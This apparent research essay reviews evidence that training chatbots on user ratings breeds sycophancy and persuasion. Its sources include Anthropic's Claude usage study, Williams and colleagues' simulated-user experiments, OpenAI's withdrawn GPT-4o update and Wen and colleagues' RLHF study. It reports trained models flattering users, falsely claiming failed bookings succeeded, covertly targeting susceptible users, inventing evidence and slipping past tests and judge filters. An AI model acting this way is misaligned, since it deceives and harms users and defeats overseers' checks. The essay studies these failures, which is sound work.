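Naveed and Fain cite a 2023 paper which found that, in the human preference data used for training, people could favour answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful. A reward model trained on such choices may learn to score agreement highly. Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o and experiments with simulated users give more direct evidence of what such training can do.

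The best evidence on ratings from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers are stalking them, call a user's partner a narcissist and advise leaving them, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send unchanged. Conversations that risked distorting beliefs most often did so by confirming what users already believed, and outright invention was rare.

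Sharma and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each conversation's potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. In a week of ordinary use in December 2025, 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were far more likely to have at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, at about 8%.

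They then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for beliefs, values and actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

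Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Several users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, but it stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. In the December conversations, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspirators.

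Harm lowers the rating only when people notice it, as in the model with ten units of effort. A person who wrongly believes that their family is plotting against them, and thanks the chatbot for exposing the plot, has no reason to click thumbs-down.

The low ratings after regret are less reassuring than they seem, because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who comes back to complain is likely to leave a bad rating too. If a user regrets a message the next day and never returns, the regret goes undetected, and any thumbs-up they gave when Claude wrote the message still counts.

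The study also can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings. Nobody assigned users to different answers, so we can't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have clicked thumbs-up for a useful paragraph elsewhere in it. Users who were delighted to have a suspicion confirmed may also have been especially likely to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that people would probably have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it.

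A reward model may not favour the same answers that users do. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit answers that distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They generated 32 answers for each conversation and examined which ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing answers by score did not make distorting ones much more common, although the thumbs data might have led one to expect that it would. It did not make them much less common either, so the reward model did not reliably discourage them.

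### When people want to be agreed with

One can object that this criticism treats a benefit as a defect. People who ask about a painful quarrel may want comfort more than a judgment about who was right, and a hedonist will count the pleasure of feeling understood as a gain. Some people also blame themselves too readily. A woman who apologizes every time her husband shouts at her does not need a chatbot to help her see his side. Approval may be warranted and useful for her, and being less willing to "repair" the relationship could be an improvement.

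Another argument for offering sycophantic AI is that developers should respect users' choices. Adults are free to choose friends who back them up, and it seems high-handed for a developer to deny them a chatbot that does the same. On this view, the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic AI after trying two others knew what they wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) lends some support to letting people choose. Participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person, then were randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. They rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI.

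The argument from respect is strongest when people know what they are choosing, and many may not. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as fair, objective or honest, and mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to a critical AI. Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets their own back has not received what they asked for, even if they enjoyed it. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

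People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. So people may simply not think about sycophancy while they are getting advice about their own lives. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people might stop preferring sycophantic AI once they noticed the sycophancy, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. A researcher could test this by telling users that a chatbot will take their side whatever they did, and counting how many still choose it. Those users' choices would deserve more weight because they knew about the sycophancy.

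A chatbot can also comfort people without approving of what they did. It can be kind to a man who shouted at his daughter, and take his exhaustion seriously, while still suggesting that he apologize. The results on tone suggest that this would be safer than taking his side, since a warm tone alone did not make people surer that they were right. Unfortunately, a warm tone did not clearly raise the quality ratings either. If a developer kept the warmth but removed the unearned approval, the chatbot would probably give better advice and get lower ratings.

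The chatbot's answer also affects the daughter. When a chatbot persuades someone not to apologize, part of the harm falls on a person who never used it and isn't asked to rate it.

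## What happened when language models were trained on user ratings

Sharma and colleagues could see which conversations with Claude people rated highly, but they couldn't tell what a model would learn from those ratings without training one on them. Researchers have trained models on feedback from simulated users, which avoids harming real people with bad advice. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users to the training of GPT-4o.

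### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They put it through a loop:

1. The model talks to a batch of simulated users, 160 for each kind of problem.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
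3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
5. The updated model talks to a new batch of users, and the loop continues until ratings stop rising.

The researchers used ratings in step 2 because the language model playing the user was bad at imitating how real people give only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the main experiments, every simulated user was willing to reward a bad answer.

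In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage these users without mentioning the consequences. When a pharmacist proposed selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the trained model called it a temporary loan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

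In the booking setting, the model had to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event through a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error message, and they tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for further details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user should go to New York in such bad weather. A user who believes she has a ticket gives an honest high rating because she doesn't find out until later that the booking failed.

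Some simulated users asked for advice because they were undecided about trying something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. Those who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. Users with political questions revealed their opinions in how they phrased them and gave higher ratings when the model agreed. The model often agreed even before training, and afterwards it endorsed the most extreme views.

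The model began doing this within a few rounds of training, without anyone instructing it to. The change was probably gradual, like the spread of farewells in Meta's chatbot, with each round favouring replies slightly more tolerant of drinking than the last. Williams and colleagues got similar results with another training method and with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

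### Two users in a hundred

Few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Susceptible users still rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, while the others preferred sound advice. The model could distinguish the two groups using notes from earlier conversations, which might describe a susceptible user as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

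For example, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the model does | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Treating users differently earns the highest average rating, so training that keeps raising ratings will tend towards it. But the average is only 0.1 higher than with sound advice for everyone, so a developer watching it would hardly notice the change. Reading a hundred random conversations would not help much either, since only about two would involve a susceptible user.

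The cue can be unrelated to weakness. In one variation, half of the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red and to give sound advice to people who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.

When nothing distinguished the users at the outset, the model had to judge them by what they wrote during the conversation, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. With the ratings in the table, a model that is unsure about a user can expect a higher rating from encouraging the user only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55%. The model's uncertainty therefore gives susceptible users some protection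 when they are rare, but they lose it if the model can consult a record of their earlier conversations.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models three public tests. In one, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes after a hint about what the user believes. In another, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and the researchers check whether its comments become kinder when the user claims to like or have written the work. In the third, it completes sentences, and software scores the results for toxicity.

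The scores were often about the same as before training, even for models trained only with susceptible users. For the model trained with 2% susceptible users, there was no difference.

The tests may have missed the harmful behaviour because they contain nothing resembling a gambler who wants permission and no notes about a susceptible user, so they never present the cue that sets it off. This is more likely than the behaviour being confined to the training situations, since it carried over to problems the models hadn't trained on, and a model trained on advice about actions also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

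Asking a model for its reasons was not much help. Williams and colleagues trained a model with users of whom 10% were susceptible, then had it write out its reasoning before replying to a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model wrote about the dangers of relapse and challenged his belief that he needed the drug. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that he needed the drug for his job and told him to take some. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. These justifications may not reflect how it arrived at its replies, but they could easily reassure a developer who skimmed them.

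### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from training on user ratings by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting did not fall by much, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Scores on the public tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added examples had worked.

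The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the judge had access to the hidden error, and its instructions listed concealing an error as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This also avoided the low rating for admitting an error, and the judge often let it through.

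The filter blocked only one way of getting a high rating. The behavior that replaced false bookings may even be harder to detect, because users eventually discover a false booking, but someone who has lost interest in a trip may never learn that the tool failed.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Some of the simulated users behaved oddly. Their risky choices always turned out well, at least in the short term, and their bookings never went through. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that only a few real people need to rate answers in this way for a model to learn to target them. That is a good reason to think such targeting could happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to persuade paid human raters that wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because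 the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

Model size is another limitation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in versions of three of the settings. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to them than to the other users.

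In the therapy setting, larger models targeted susceptible users less (a correlation of −0.84). In the other two settings, larger models targeted them more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on actions and 0.72 for politics. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough on its own to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only when the researchers also explicitly described susceptible users as vulnerable and removed the differences in how users wrote. Larger models thus seem better both at heeding an explicit reason for caution and at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

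Two mid-sized models with no safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not prevent harm. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same user, so their method could reinforce only behaviour that a model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues chose the best ten of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of entering the training data.

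These experiments also show that a model can earn high ratings harmlessly. For example, simulated users in the therapy and advice settings gave higher ratings to replies that asked them a question. But when a second language model played the same users, its ratings often disagreed with the first model's. The models trained in these experiments were all much smaller than the largest commercial ones, so it is uncertain which of the two trends would continue in larger models.

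### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

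OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

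A new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

The honest answer wins while w is below 0.4, and the flattering one wins above that. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

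Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

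Journalists describe a sharper disagreement than OpenAI does. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, reports that one candidate version of the model, known inside the company as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarizing the same investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on tests and that some testers worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, people who had used the model at length had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings.

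OpenAI does not explain why reactions looked good in the A/B test but bad within two days of the full release. Perhaps people recognized the flattery once everyone had the same version and could compare answers. For example, someone told that their business idea is brilliant may stop believing it when a friend with a worse idea gets the same praise.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates. Most of these promises concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and none rules out training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

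### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's account establishes that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, that the resulting model was more sycophantic, and that its main measures of user approval failed to reveal the problem, but not that the ratings caused it. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It made several changes together and then reversed them together, so neither the launch nor the rollback shows the effect of any single change. It has not published results for a model trained the same way without the ratings.

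User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning. If the report is right, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have added to an existing tendency.

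Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a much stronger tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealized form of RLHF with unlimited data. The standard formula for this case multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A model that flatters users 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would flatter them about 40% of the time after training if d/β is 1, and about 83% if d/β is 3. The paper attributes sycophancy to the preferences themselves, so a more accurate reward model would not remove it. Real training only approximates the formula, and could amplify flattery by more or less.

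Han and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, comparing three versions of Meta AI that differed only in the weight given to hearts. A reward model based on paid raters' choices also scored the three versions for helpfulness.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
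| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Here the ratings clearly caused the changes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues did not measure agreement with users' mistakes, so the experiment shows that training on ratings can make a chatbot sweeter and less helpful, but does not show whether it makes one sycophantic in the stricter sense.

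Some people liked the agreeable manner. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people.

### What developers do with ratings now

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account of the April update, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* stated that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If the employees' account of HH is right, that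 measure would not have stopped the April update.

OpenAI still trains on how people use ChatGPT. Under its policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI may train on individual customers' conversations unless they opt out, and it excludes business customers' data by default. According to an OpenAI help page, people who have opted out can still rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and this feedback includes the entire conversation. The policies don't state how much a thumbs-up counts towards a model's reward.

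In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up and whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and concluded that such models are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often used the thumbs-up like a heart at the end of a chat. They also tended to skip it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up undervalues questions. Thumbs-up were also more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so the predictor could score the topic instead of the quality of the reply.

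Meta's team therefore based its main reward on trained annotators' choices, and used predicted reactions only to help choose good replies for training. This did not prevent every failure. For the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, users who chatted at all chatted 2.9% less. If a reward model scores new replies higher in more than 65% of comparisons, the team now treats that as a warning that training has gone too far.

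Correcting the reward may not be enough to stop an unwanted behavior. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying emojis from earlier messages in the conversations, and a flattering tone might persist in the same way.

The team's overall goal was also engagement, and it asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging. In week-long A/B tests after the launch, seven of the eight new versions increased use of the characters, the best by 19.4%. A lonely person who chats for longer may be better off or may be seeing less of their friends, and neither the annotations nor the tests were designed to measure which.

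*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a more direct use of ratings, in a search system whose training reward includes likes minus dislikes, divided by the number of page views and clicks. The division keeps popular pages from scoring higher just because more people see them, but a like still counts the same whether the answer was right or confirmed a user's mistake.

Another model's verdicts are a flawed substitute for users' feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions that models made to their answers with and without access to users' feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem much more often, yet models acting as judges frequently rated revisions that hadn't fixed it higher. The feedback was used to identify a particular fault, and the models weren't rewarded for pleasing the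 users who gave it. For example, if a user complains that a recipe leaves out the oven temperature, the developer knows what to fix and can check that the next version includes it.

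## Whether greater persuasive skill widens the gap

The models researchers trained on simulated users' ratings were small, and today's best models are far more persuasive. A persuasive chatbot can get high ratings by convincing people it has helped them when it hasn't. But better models are also better at helping, so it is unclear whether the gap between reported satisfaction and wellbeing will grow as models become more persuasive. A wider gap would not necessarily mean that people are worse off.

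### A wider gap or worse lives

In the model with ten units of effort, a is the system's skill at improving lives and b is its skill at raising reports by other means. A system that maximizes the report produces

rise in wellbeing = √10 × a² / √(a² + b²)

gap = √10 × b² / √(a² + b²)

and the report rises by the sum of the two.

| | Rise in report | Rise in wellbeing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skills (a = 1, b = 1) | 4.47 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
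| Only report-raising skill doubles (a = 1, b = 2) | 7.07 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| Both skills double (a = 2, b = 2) | 8.94 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Only skill at helping doubles (a = 2, b = 1) | 7.07 | 5.66 | 1.41 |

If only the system's skill at raising reports doubles, it cuts the effort it puts into improving lives from five units to two. People gain less than before but are still better off than without the system. If both skills double, the gap and the gain in wellbeing both double. The report rises by 7.07 whichever one of the two skills doubles, so a company that sees only its scores can't tell whether its product has become more helpful or more persuasive.

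Between these cases, the gap and wellbeing usually grow together. If skill at raising reports doubles, people gain more than before as long as skill at helping grows by at least 30%, but the gap still widens unless skill at helping grows more than fivefold.

People do worse if raising reports also does harm they don't notice. If that harm occurs at the rate that made them break even in the original model (h = 1), doubling only the skill at raising reports makes them lose 1.41.

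The argument that the gap will widen starts from the claim that better models are more persuasive. Training on people's approval rewards models for using that skill, even if nobody intends it to. People mostly don't notice, so they don't lower their ratings to compensate. If all this is true, the gap will widen unless models improve much faster at helping than at persuading. People would gain less than they do now only if models also improved very little at helping.

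### Whether better models are more persuasive

Most of the evidence comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the statement with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is how much higher their final agreement was than that of people who had no such conversation.

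Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to build them. But later training could matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version thought to be the same size.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. A developer who selects replies by predicted thumbs-up uses the same procedure with a different target.

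These sources of persuasive skill had different effects on accuracy. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Selecting replies for persuasion made the open models more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. Accuracy is only one part of being helpful, but these results suggest that greater size improves both skills in the effort model, while training on people's reactions may improve only the skill of raising reports.

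The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, and this tended to make them less accurate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models available in August 2025 raised support for a pro-immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Telling models to rely on information raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 points to 20 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Opinions moved less in conversations where the model rebutted the user or acknowledged uncertainty. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training for persuasion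 could discourage some of the same honest habits as training on ratings.

The most demanding comparison is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. A model that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater lost this advantage.

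Persuasion and ratings also rose together in this experiment. The unrestricted model was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down one. On scales from 0 to 100, people also rated its arguments about 12 points stronger, felt they had learned about 12 points more, and enjoyed the conversation about 6 points more. They may really have learned more, since the unrestricted model made three times as many checkable claims. But feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was also barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. People may therefore rate a conversation that left them with false beliefs as highly as one that taught them facts.

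*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar association in an experiment on nine controversial topics. More capable models were more persuasive, and the more persuasive models received more positive reactions. Weak persuaders received more neutral or negative reactions and often left people more attached to their original opinion.

### Training that rewards being convincing

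All these models were told to persuade, but a chatbot trained on ratings has no such instructions. The argument therefore also needs evidence that training on approval can by itself make a model more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an often-cited test of this.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one specialized in the task and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model received a reward when its programs passed two easy tests, which imitated how people check code. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

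| | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. The trained model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed.

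However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, since people can't check everything.

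Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward. They used a newer model and gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so their results don't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the software cut off about a third of the problems.

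The effort model is consistent with both results. A language model that can't see the passage has almost no skill at finding the right answer, so nearly all its reward has to come from sounding right. Once it can see the passage, being right becomes a good way to earn reward. This suggests that training on approval is most dangerous where real help is hardest to give. A chatbot can fix a spreadsheet formula, but it can do little about a long illness or a bereavement, so in those cases it may earn more approval by changing how people feel about the conversation.

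The choice of reward target also matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Training harder on the same reward

Developers can also widen the gap by training harder on an imperfect reward, even if the model is no more persuasive. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In these experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and a language model trained against an imperfect imitation of it. The gold score first rose and then fell, roughly following

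gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the imitation. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to its starting level of zero when d is 7.4. A developer who saw only the imitation's score could train well past the peak without knowing it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller models exploited simple features such as answer length more strongly, so larger models may avoid some of the crudest failures. Researchers still don't fully understand how the effect depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments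 varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it.

These results are good evidence that more training can eventually make a model worse. They have little bearing on persuasion, because the gold model's scoring never changed, while a conversation can change a person's judgment before they rate it.

### Whether people learn to discount it

Users may learn to be wary of persuasion, as shoppers do with salesmen. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, GPT-4.5 argued against whatever the student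 had answered.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model that had been right all four previous times persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61%. So students did learn, but most still gave in to the model that had misled them. They had felt unsure about the last question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

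Without the correct answers, participants didn't learn to discount bad advice. Across the experiments, a consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives seldom find out quickly or clearly if its advice was wrong. Someone who leaves a job on its advice may not know for years whether that was a good decision, and will never see how staying would have turned out.

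People resist some bad advice. In their five-day chatbot study, Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. But this protection should weaken as models get better at giving reasons.

### Critics and debate

If a second AI system criticized the first one's answer or argued for the opposite one, people could be harder to mislead. Persuasive skill might then help people find the truth, because a judge hears a strong case for each side. Khan and colleagues reached this conclusion in their 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

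Wen and colleagues list critics, debate and automatically written tests as promising ways to help human evaluators, but note that few studies had tried them on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately built to write them, but little better than guessing on models trained on human approval.

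Critics should work best where there is something to check, such as a passage or a program. If a chatbot tells a man that his marriage is as good as most, a critic could point out that the chatbot has only his side of the story, but it could not check how good the marriage is. Training the critic on the same man's ratings would also push it toward pleasing him.

### From politics to one's own life

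People know their own lives better than they know immigration policy, so they should be harder to persuade about how their lives are going. A chatbot can overwhelm someone with unfamiliar statistics about taxes, but it has few facts to offer about whether their week was good. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that manipulation differed between politics, finance and health and between countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics also didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded.

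But chatbots can influence some judgments about one's own life. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot that took people's side in a real conflict from their own lives made them surer they had been right. And a thumbs-up requires a much easier judgment than whether one's life is going well. The user only has to believe the answer was good, and may have asked because they couldn't judge that themselves.

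The effects of persuasion also fade. In the comparison with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading limits the lasting influence of a single conversation, but it does little to keep persuasion from distorting a rating collected as the conversation ends, when the effect is strongest.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured directly whether the gap grows with persuasive skill. The persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion and sometimes ratings of the conversation, but not whether people's lives went better afterwards. The experiments on training with ratings measure harmful answers, mostly those given to simulated users.

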